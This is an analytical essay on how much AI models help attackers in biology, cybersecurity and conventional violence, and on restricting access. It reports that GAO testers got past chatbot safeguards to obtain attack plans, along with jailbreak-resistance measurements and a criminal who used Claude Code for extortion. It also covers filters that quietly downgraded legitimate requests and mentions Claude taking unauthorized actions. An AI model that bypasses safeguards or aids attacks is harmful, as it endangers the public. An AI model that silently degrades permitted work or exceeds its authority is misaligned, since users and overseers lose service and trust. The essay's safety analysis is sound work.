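SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic risks, has a practical virology test on how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). The experts' average score is 0.22 out of 1. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in September. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer exercises in planning how to obtain a dangerous virus, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 on these as notable.

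The scores show that a model without safeguards has knowledge that most novices lack, but they are weaker evidence of what a novice could do with it. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Anthropic plans to stop using another of its tests, on designing DNA, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a living cell.

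### A laboratory trial of novices

The best evidence about what people achieve comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone, and attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use routinely and isn't known to cause disease.

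Seventy-six of the 153 people could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

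| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| Typical task, estimated by pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. AI seems to have helped with growing cells, and people who had it succeeded about six days sooner on average. That result is less firm than it looks, because Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can only detect an improvement. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05 instead of 0.025.

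The pooled estimate, which uses more of the data, gives a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also found that people with AI got further through almost every stage of the work. A person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but the trial ended too early to tell.

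So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

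Still, Active Site's trial makes a very large effect unlikely. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, set the first threshold in his epidemic model at an extra 10% of graduates succeeding with AI. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of that threshold, although the trial's participants and tasks were not quite the ones he specified.

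Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. This is a reason to be cautious about uplift estimates based on surveys of similar experts, including some of the figures in Righetti's model.

Of the participants with AI, 95% failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had access to o3, the model that had outscored nearly all the virologists on SecureBio's test. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work.

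Unlike the trial's participants, a real attacker would have to find the materials, set up a laboratory and link the steps into one project, all without attracting attention. But he could also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and get better at using AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders and had a representative on the advisory board. The forum's members might welcome a finding that AI helped little, but Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

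### The same generation of models on a computer

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities got a much more striking result with models from about the same period. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also been tested on four of the sets, and novices with AI did better than them on three.

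The study behind these numbers was small. Ten people without a science background did most of the question sets, alternating between AI and the internet alone, and 47 with a technical background typically did one programming task each. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and might not have lost with more time. A large ratio can also come from a low starting point. For example, someone who goes from answering 5% of questions correctly to 21% has improved about fourfold but still gets most of them wrong.

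Even so, the interval excludes a small effect, and the difference from Active Site's result is too large to be explained by the choice of models. The most likely explanation is that AI helps much more with knowledge and analysis than with lab work. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so novices weren't getting the full benefit of the models even on tasks that needed no manual skill. This gap may close as people get used to AI, or as models take over more of the work.

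### What newer models add in biology

Both studies used models that are well over a year old, but the September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still relies on the studies for its evidence about novices. Newer evidence comes mainly from AI companies and covers planning instead of laboratory work.

In a small early trial that RAND published in 2024, teams planned a biological attack with or without a chatbot, and their plans did not differ statistically significantly in how workable they were. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how, a year later, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials of this kind showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

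In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which people used its models to write virology protocols. Nobody produced a complete protocol. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, people who used Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. But users of Opus 4.5, which is older still, averaged only 5.6. Either progress was uneven or the results vary a good deal by chance, and both possibilities make the drop to 4.3 harder to interpret.

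Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial, with no laboratory work, that compared the company's open-weight model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial this small could miss a useful amount of help.

Anthropic's September system card also describes exercises in which specialists tried to plan attacks with Claude Mythos 5.1. Biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Of three chemists, two rated it as useful as a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows, who were not weapons specialists, to design a harmful agent. Reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they had to draw on their own scientific knowledge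 to get useful answers.

The model's mistakes help to explain this. Its first plans were too optimistic, and some of its figures were guesses. People who knew enough to challenge it usually caught these errors, while people who knew less relied on them. The errors therefore reduce the value of the same advice more for a novice than for an expert. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

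AI already seems to narrow the gap between ordinary biologists and specialists. In another of Anthropic's exercises, five teams, each with biologists and skilled AI users, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' work from that of general microbiologists. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants using Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these results from Anthropic's system card, along with the finding that no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants can misjudge how much a tool helped them. In Active Site's trial, people without AI became more confident over time that it would have helped, while those who had it became less confident.

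The companies nevertheless treat their models as if they could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic does so for Mythos 5.1, though it admits that it is hard to be sure the model has this ability. OpenAI takes a similar position in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which puts three models in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk. These decisions are precautionary, and no company has published a laboratory result that confirms them. Anthropic's next threshold is for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, and Mowshowitz criticizes the company for not saying what score would trigger it. Anthropic found it much harder to decide whether Mythos 5 crossed that threshold than it had for earlier models, and judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

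For biological weapons, AI has probably made people with some training more capable, but it has not been shown to let a complete novice make a virus. Biosecurity experts mostly share this view. Several interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more concerned about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist who gets stuck is more likely to use AI's advice correctly than a loner with no scientific background.

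This conclusion could soon be out of date, and it rests partly on what researchers have chosen to test. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory side. Aum Shinrikyo's members made a nerve gas but released it badly, and an AI model good at logistics might have helped them more with the release than with the chemistry. A novice with AI could also work with someone who has the practical skills, which none of these trials tested.

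### Cyberattack

In a cyberattack, a model can do much of the work itself. It can search a program for weaknesses, write code to exploit them and try again when the code fails. The user needs no manual skill and may not have to understand each step, so testing the model comes much closer to testing what the user could achieve.

The newest models do very well on such tests. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI (2026) has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved that rating for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced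 abilities to a group of testers at first.

In August 2025, Anthropic said that one criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demand ransoms. The tool did much of the technical work, including getting into networks and selecting which data to take. A skilled criminal could have attacked some of those organisations without AI, but probably not so many at once. The models available then were much weaker than today's.

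AI has therefore more clearly changed who can carry out a serious cyberattack than who can make a biological weapon. One person with access to a capable model without its safeguards can now do work that used to take a team. It is less certain how far this extends to people with no technical background, because these tests measure the model rather than a novice using it. Real networks also have defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

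A cyberattack rarely kills anyone directly, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid could. Most cybercriminals want money, so the greater uplift from AI is in an area where the threat of punishment can deter more of the likely attackers.

### Attacks in which someone used AI

Researchers have recently begun to collect cases of violent attackers who used chatbots. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2026) analyses twelve violent plots in Europe and North America. It examines the use of AI in preparing attacks and excludes its use for propaganda. The article opens with a teenager whom Montreal police arrested in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning but have released few details, so what the AI contributed is unclear.

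Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist activity, has collected a broader set of cases. By November 2026 it had counted more than 30 publicly known cases of people using AI to prepare or carry out violence, and linked them to more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. The death toll includes everyone who died in the attacks, including any who would have died even if the attackers had not used AI.

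On New Year's Day 2025, an American soldier blew up a rented vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel and killed himself. The explosion slightly injured seven other people. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet. He belonged to the army's special forces and used fireworks and fuel, so he could almost certainly have done the same without AI.

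In May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Investigators found that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He also had an accomplice who, according to prosecutors, shipped him chemicals and experimented with him. AI may have saved him time or improved the bomb, but instructions were already easy to find online, and he could probably have made a bomb without AI.

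The attack near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November was the deadliest of the three. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaida-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. Indian investigators said the cell included several doctors and had stockpiled a large amount of explosive material. People with that much education, money and time had other ways to learn. According to ICCT, Boko Haram's members used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful, but they already had experience before they turned to AI.

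### Why the counts can't show cause

Many people, including attackers, now ask chatbots about almost everything, so counting the attackers who used one doesn't measure how much it helped them. Suppose 100 people plan attacks in a year and 40 of them use a chatbot while doing so. Even if the chatbot makes no difference to any of them, a thorough researcher will find 40 cases of AI-assisted violence. If 60 of the next year's 100 planners use one, the count rises by half with no increase in attacks.

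Now suppose that AI enables ten people to attack who would otherwise have given up. The researcher finds 50 cases in the first year instead of 40, but cannot tell from the count that ten of them depended on AI. To know that, the researcher would need to know what each attacker could have done without AI, or how many attacks there would have been if nobody had it.

The way researchers find cases makes it harder to tell how much AI adds. They select plots that involved AI, so they have no comparison group of similar attackers who didn't use it. A conversation with a chatbot also leaves a record that the police can recover, whereas a conversation with a friend or an hour in a library may leave none. Some of the growth in known cases could come from the police learning to look for such records.

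Collections of cases seldom include people who asked a chatbot for help, got a useless answer and gave up, or people whom a chatbot talked out of an attack. These omissions can make AI look more useful to attackers than it is. Other omissions can make it look less useful, because an attacker may delete his conversations or run a model on his own computer, and police may never publish what they found.

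Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, and that this makes it hard to know whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and hardly any of the recipients have attacked anyone, so something other than lack of knowledge must be stopping them.

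A better study of conventional attacks would compare how often inexperienced attackers' homemade bombs worked before and after chatbots became common, including in failed plots. It would still have to account for changes in policing and ingredient controls, but it would at least measure whether attackers had become more capable.

Little evidence so far suggests that AI has changed who can carry out conventional violence. People need no scientific advice to attack with guns, knives or vehicles. AI probably makes planning quicker, and it may help attackers make bombs, which fail more often than guns. Either could affect the outcome of a particular attack, even if AI adds few new attackers.

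Chatbots might also affect whether someone wants to attack. ICCT cites researchers who argue that features of chatbots tend to reinforce radicalisation. If so, AI could lead more people to attempt violence without making any of them more capable of it, and uplift trials with volunteers would not detect the change.

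## Can access to dangerous AI capabilities be restricted, and what do blocked users do instead?

An AI company can try to deny attackers dangerous help at several stages, from choosing what a model learns to deciding whether to release it. These measures stop different people, and almost all also obstruct biologists, security engineers and others with good reasons to ask.

### Ways to restrict a model

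Developers can start restricting dangerous capabilities before they train a model. Models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from public web pages. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reports that developers can filter this text to reduce harmful content. A model that wasn't trained on a document about making a weapon can't repeat it, even for someone who has a copy of the model and has removed its other safeguards. But vaccine researchers may need the same document. A model may also infer missing facts from what it has learned, or find them with a search tool, so filtering is probably better at withholding rare technical details than textbook knowledge.

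Companies then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals cost little to run, and they stop people who ask openly and give up after the first attempt. However, the model can judge a request only from the conversation, so it can't always tell a student from a poisoner when both ask the same question.

Filters, also called classifiers, are separate AI systems that check questions and answers and can stop the main model from responding. For example, the cybersecurity filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is meant to block requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences (The Hacker News, 2026). A filter can catch what the model's own training misses, but it uses computing power on everything it checks. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* puts the cost of Anthropic's biological weapons filters at close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

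Identity checks screen the customer instead of the question. They allow tiered access, in which a company gives its most capable model, or a version with fewer filters, only to customers it has approved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Tiered access should work well against most lone actors, who rarely have a laboratory or a security firm to vouch for them, but it would not have stopped a biodefence researcher like Bruce Ivins. Much of the burden falls on students and independent researchers, who have no institution to vouch for them either.

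A company can ban an account only after the user has made a request. GAO describes one developer that collects information on people who break its rules and stops them from using its model again. Bans can fail to prevent an attack. OpenAI, for example, had already banned the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada. But bans can make a filter more effective by limiting repeated attempts. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous question in 20. Someone who asks once has a 5% chance of getting an answer, and someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance. If the company bans users after three blocked questions, that chance falls to 14%. A ban lasts only if the company recognises the person when they return, so it works better alongside identity checks.

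Finally, a company can withhold the model, either by selling access without publishing the weights (the trained parameters) or by keeping the model for its own staff. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were already heavily using a model more capable than Mythos 5, and the company had no plans to release the stronger model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model inside the company prevents every outsider, however skilled, from using it unless somebody steals the weights, but it also denies the public all the benefits.

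### The cost to legitimate users

Anderljung and Hazell describe a misuse-use trade-off, in which a restriction that prevents more misuse usually prevents more legitimate use too. The balance depends on how precisely the restriction can separate the two.

Precision is hard to achieve when attackers are rare. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions about viruses every day, and ten of those questions come from people who mean harm. A filter that blocks 95% of the harmful questions and 1% of the harmless ones will stop nine or ten harmful questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99.9% of the people it blocks are innocent. The filter would be nearly useless for interdiction, because the police can't investigate 10,000 people a day. It could still be useful as means restriction, because that doesn't require anyone to identify the attackers.

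Whether 10,000 blocked questions are acceptable depends on the subject. Few people need detailed help with making a virus more dangerous, and most of them work in institutions that a company could check. In cybersecurity, however, defenders routinely look for software flaws and need much the same help as attackers. Restrictions therefore do the most harm to legitimate users in cybersecurity, the field where AI's uplift is clearest. A company that fears lawsuits over an attack may also block far more than it should.

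Fable 5 was an early example of the friction that access restrictions can cause. Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public, partly because it was skilled at getting past cyber defences. In June the company released Fable 5, a version with new filters, to everyone. Within days it was changing course after criticism that it had quietly downgraded certain requests, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. A quiet downgrade is arguably worse than an open refusal, because a researcher who doesn't know about it may think a poor answer is the best the model can do. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* treats the added filters and a new data-retention rule as separate measures, and argues that one misplaced element can badly damage an otherwise comprehensive safety policy.

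### How well do the safeguards hold?

In spring 2026, GAO investigators got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November. Two plans were for bombings and two for attacks on the electricity grid. In every case, safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them. Each plan took less than 12 hours to obtain. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

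The test shows that the safeguards on the most popular chatbots did not stop a persistent user. It is weaker evidence of uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, and says the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved is an estimate, because no comparison group tried to write the same plans without AI. A plan is also only part of an attack. Still, if Righetti is roughly right about how fast would-be attackers lose interest, saving several weeks would keep some people from giving up.

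Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation that collects cases of AI-assisted violence, took a broader approach and put nearly 2,500 questions to 27 models. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports these results:

- The models refused fully in 57% of cases.
- In 15% of cases they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway.
- About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.
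- The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third in some other categories.

The averages depend on which models were sampled, and only four of the 27 were closed models of the kind most people use. Two others were open-weight models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, these two account for only about 7 of the 43 percentage points by which the group fell short of full refusal. The test was also easy for the models because each question stood alone, and Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as a minimum.

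The safety of chatbots varies widely between companies. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in that test, and two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN found a similar spread in late 2025, when researchers posing as 13-year-old boys asked ten chatbots for help with school shootings and other attacks. Eight of the ten were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time.

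Some safeguards on the most dangerous subjects have become much harder to defeat. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, reported this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The institute's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to ignore its safeguards across a wide range of requests. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. According to the UK government's summary, every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies.

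Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the institute, the US government and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one, and suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

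In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from AI models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Specialists did the testing, so a beginner with the same budget might not succeed.

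ChatGPT and Claude failed GAO's test in the spring, but models from the same companies passed FAR.AI's in July. The models were probably different, since Fable 5 came out only in June, and so were the requests. Anthropic's newest filters concentrate on cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model, whereas GAO asked about bombs and the electricity grid. Companies seem to have put their strongest protection where an attack could do the most damage, and much less where lone actors have usually operated. That priority is defensible, but it means we can infer little from good results on biology about whether a model would help someone build a bomb. Even the good results take continuous work and significant resources to maintain, as GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) points out.

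### Where can a blocked user go?

A refusal prevents harm only if the person can't easily get equally good help elsewhere. Companies can count the requests they refuse, but they can't see what blocked users do next, so nearly all the evidence is about which alternatives exist rather than how often people use them.

Attackers probably switch between chatbots more readily than suicidal people switch between methods. An attacker is unlikely to be attached to a particular chatbot, and trying another takes a few minutes.

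The easiest alternative is a model from a company with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's results suggest that in July an attacker blocked by Anthropic or OpenAI could have gone to xAI or Google. A restriction's effect therefore depends heavily on the company with the weakest safeguards. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a restriction blocks 100 people, and the alternatives give them 90%, 60% or 20% as much help as the blocked model would have.

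| What blocked people do | Help they get, compared with the blocked model | One company restricts | All companies restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0% | 30 people | 30 people |
| Use another company's model | 90% | 30 people | 0 |
| Use an open-weight model | 60% | 20 people | 35 people |
| Use the web alone | 20% | 20 people | 35 people |
| **Share of the help withheld** | | **57%** | **72%** |

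If open-weight models improved until they also gave 90% as much help, the bottom row would fall to 51% and about 62%, even if nobody changed which alternative they used. More people would probably switch to open-weight models, though.

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to remove because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Filters and account bans protect an open-weight model only while a company runs it for customers. Falcon3's good ranking applies only to the model as published, before anyone alters it.

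Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones, at least in cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The strongest closed models may have a longer lead. The institute and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights became public in July 2026. It completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. If the usual gap applied to Mythos, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026, but this is an extrapolation from weaker models. The gap in biology could also differ, because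 it may depend on what data each developer used.

An open-weight model is a worse substitute than its test scores suggest, for several reasons. Removing its safeguards can damage its performance. The largest models need far more computing power than a home computer has, though a user can avoid this problem if someone else runs an altered copy and sells access to it. Someone acting alone also has to find out which model to use and get it working, which is a smaller obstacle of the kind that makes some people lose interest.

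People blocked from using an AI model can still use the web. Judging by Active Site's trial, the web was roughly as useful to a complete novice in a laboratory as the AI models of mid-2025, so withholding those models would probably have prevented little. But the web is a much poorer substitute for a model that can write and test exploit code by itself.

A human expert might be the best substitute, but most lone actors don't have one. Asking an expert for help with a weapon is also risky because the expert may call the police, a risk that people avoid by using an altered model on a private computer. If restrictions on AI pushed some people back towards human advisers, the police would be more likely to hear about them.

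Restricting one model can prevent only the extra help it gives attackers beyond their best alternative. Once filters reduce its help to what attackers can get elsewhere, stricter filters mainly inconvenience honest users. But if five companies offer equally dangerous help, each can correctly argue that restricting its own model would achieve almost nothing, although restricting all five might achieve a lot. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for every company, made up of defences that at least one developer already uses.

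### What a few months are worth

If open-weight models match the best closed ones within four to seven months, restrictions on closed models mainly delay the spread of a capability. Righetti's central estimate is that AI could add about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. On that estimate, a perfect restriction that lasted four to seven months would lower the chance of an epidemic by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, avoiding about 4,000 to 7,000 expected deaths.

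That is a large benefit for a few months' inconvenience, but small compared with the risk that remains. Over 20 years, a six-month delay would avoid only about a fortieth of the risk that AI adds. If governments could halve the added risk for the whole period, for example by detecting and containing outbreaks faster, they would avoid about 20 times as much risk as the delay would.

Restricting access and building defences can work together, because defenders can use the delay to prepare. Suppose defenders need a year after first seeing a dangerous capability to put a defence in place. If attackers get the capability immediately, they have a year to use it before the defence is ready, but a six-month delay reduces that to six months.

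How much defenders can do in that time varies by field. In cybersecurity, a company can give a new model to defenders first, and a flaw they fix stays fixed in every system that installs the update. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic found its Mythos-class model could turn some newly disclosed flaws into working exploits within hours instead of weeks. Defenders have much less time once attackers have a similar model, so a head start of several months would be very valuable. In biology, a few months make less difference because new vaccines and better ventilation can take years.

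OpenAI's GPT-2 is an early example of a company delaying a model's release to gain time. OpenAI held back the full model in 2019 out of concern about misuse, released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. By then the harms it feared had not appeared, and other developers' alternatives probably contributed to the decision, according to The Decoder. Because there was so little harm, we can't learn from this case how well a delay works when the danger is real.

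### Should governments rely on restriction or resilience?

Helen Toner of CSET argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that preventing people from getting dangerous capabilities can't work for long. The first model with a given ability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, so more and more developers can build one. Stopping all of them would take increasingly intrusive control over computers and research. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thinks governments should use it to prepare.

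The AI Security Institute's figures support Toner on timing, since a gap of four to seven months is short and has been shrinking. But they don't show that restriction is a mistake, because her buffer exists partly as a result of companies restricting their best models in the meantime. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos in April, there would have been almost no time to prepare.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also emphasise preparation, calling societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience is attractive because it still works when blocked users switch to other tools. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is protected whether the attacker used Claude, an altered open-weight model or no AI at all. Resilience also works against states and experts, whom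 access restriction hardly affects. But it reduces the harm from an attack without necessarily preventing it, and the remaining harm from a fast-spreading engineered virus could be enormous. Resilience would not help in Bostrom's worst cases, in which a single successful attack ends civilisation.

Amodei relies more on what developers do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that people can get any model to ignore its training, and he presents filters as the next line of defence against biological weapons. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether people can misuse an AI system to attack computers or build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. This is true of a single closed model but less so of all available models taken together, because good filters on Claude don't affect what an attacker can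 get from other models.

His answer is what he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a safety practice, job candidates and sometimes customers start to prefer Anthropic, and other companies copy the practice to compete. FAR.AI's results suggest that this had worked only partly by July 2026, since only two of the four companies had strong safeguards. He also wants the law to require testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wrote in June that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. A law could constrain companies that market pressure doesn't, but it wouldn't remove the open-weight models already in circulation.

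Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for restricting a capability (severe harm, inadequate later measures and a targeted restriction) help decide between these positions case by case. Help with making a contagious virus fits these conditions well, because a society can't fully recover from a bad epidemic and few people need the help. For most cyberattacks, the case for resilience is stronger. The damage is usually repairable, defenders need the same tools, and the best evidence of open-weight models catching up comes from cybersecurity. Help with a conventional attack is harder to place. The instructions are often already on the web, but refusing to assemble them into a plan inconveniences honest users very little.

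### Fable 5 goes offline

On 12 June 2026, two days after Axios reported Amodei's call for the power to reverse releases, the US government ordered his company, Anthropic, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government relied on existing export controls, which normally limit what companies can send abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public.

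The order shows that a government can get a closed model withdrawn from hundreds of millions of people almost at once, which nobody could do with an open-weight model. It also shows that a restriction can affect far more people than intended when a company can't sort its users. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic said it had to cut off everybody to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks might make a future order less disruptive, but nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous, as Kaczynski and Ivins, both Americans, show.

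The dispute over the order was largely about whether attackers could simply switch to another model. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. By this account, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done just as well with a competitor's product.

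Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. Its argument also applies only to the abilities in that demonstration. Fable 5's filters are meant to block abilities that its competitors lack, and a bypass that released those would give users something they couldn't readily get elsewhere. Anthropic said nobody had shown it such a bypass. Since the government did not publish its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether officials were worried about something more serious or had misjudged a minor finding.

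Anthropic said it planned for imperfect filters by trying to ensure that any bypass would either be narrow or require a lot of resources, and by monitoring use to detect and shut down successful attacks. This monitoring involved keeping customers' data for 30 days, which the company said hurt its relations with them. It also complained that if regulators recalled a model for every narrow bypass, they would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. That is plausible, given that the UK's testers found some weakness in every system they examined. A workable rule would have to depend on how much dangerous help a bypass gives beyond what is already available, and not just on whether one exists.

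Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2. We probably couldn't have learned much about attacks from the order in any case, because serious attacks are too rare for a short interruption to change their number noticeably.

### Anthropic pauses new releases

In November, Anthropic voluntarily restricted access. Amodei wrote in his essay that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse filters, which he said were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The six-week delay in the headline is separate from this pause. It applies to the training of Anthropic's next model and is mainly meant to give the company time to protect its weights from theft and improve the model's alignment.

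Five months earlier, Anthropic had defended Fable 5's filters as substantially more effective than those on any previous model. The two statements are compatible, because if a filter lets through one dangerous answer in a thousand, that answer does more harm when it comes from a better model. But the pause means that a company with a strong commercial reason to release its models judged that filters alone would not make them safe enough. It withheld them instead, which blocks honest customers as well as attackers. Companies may have to do this repeatedly if models improve faster than filters.

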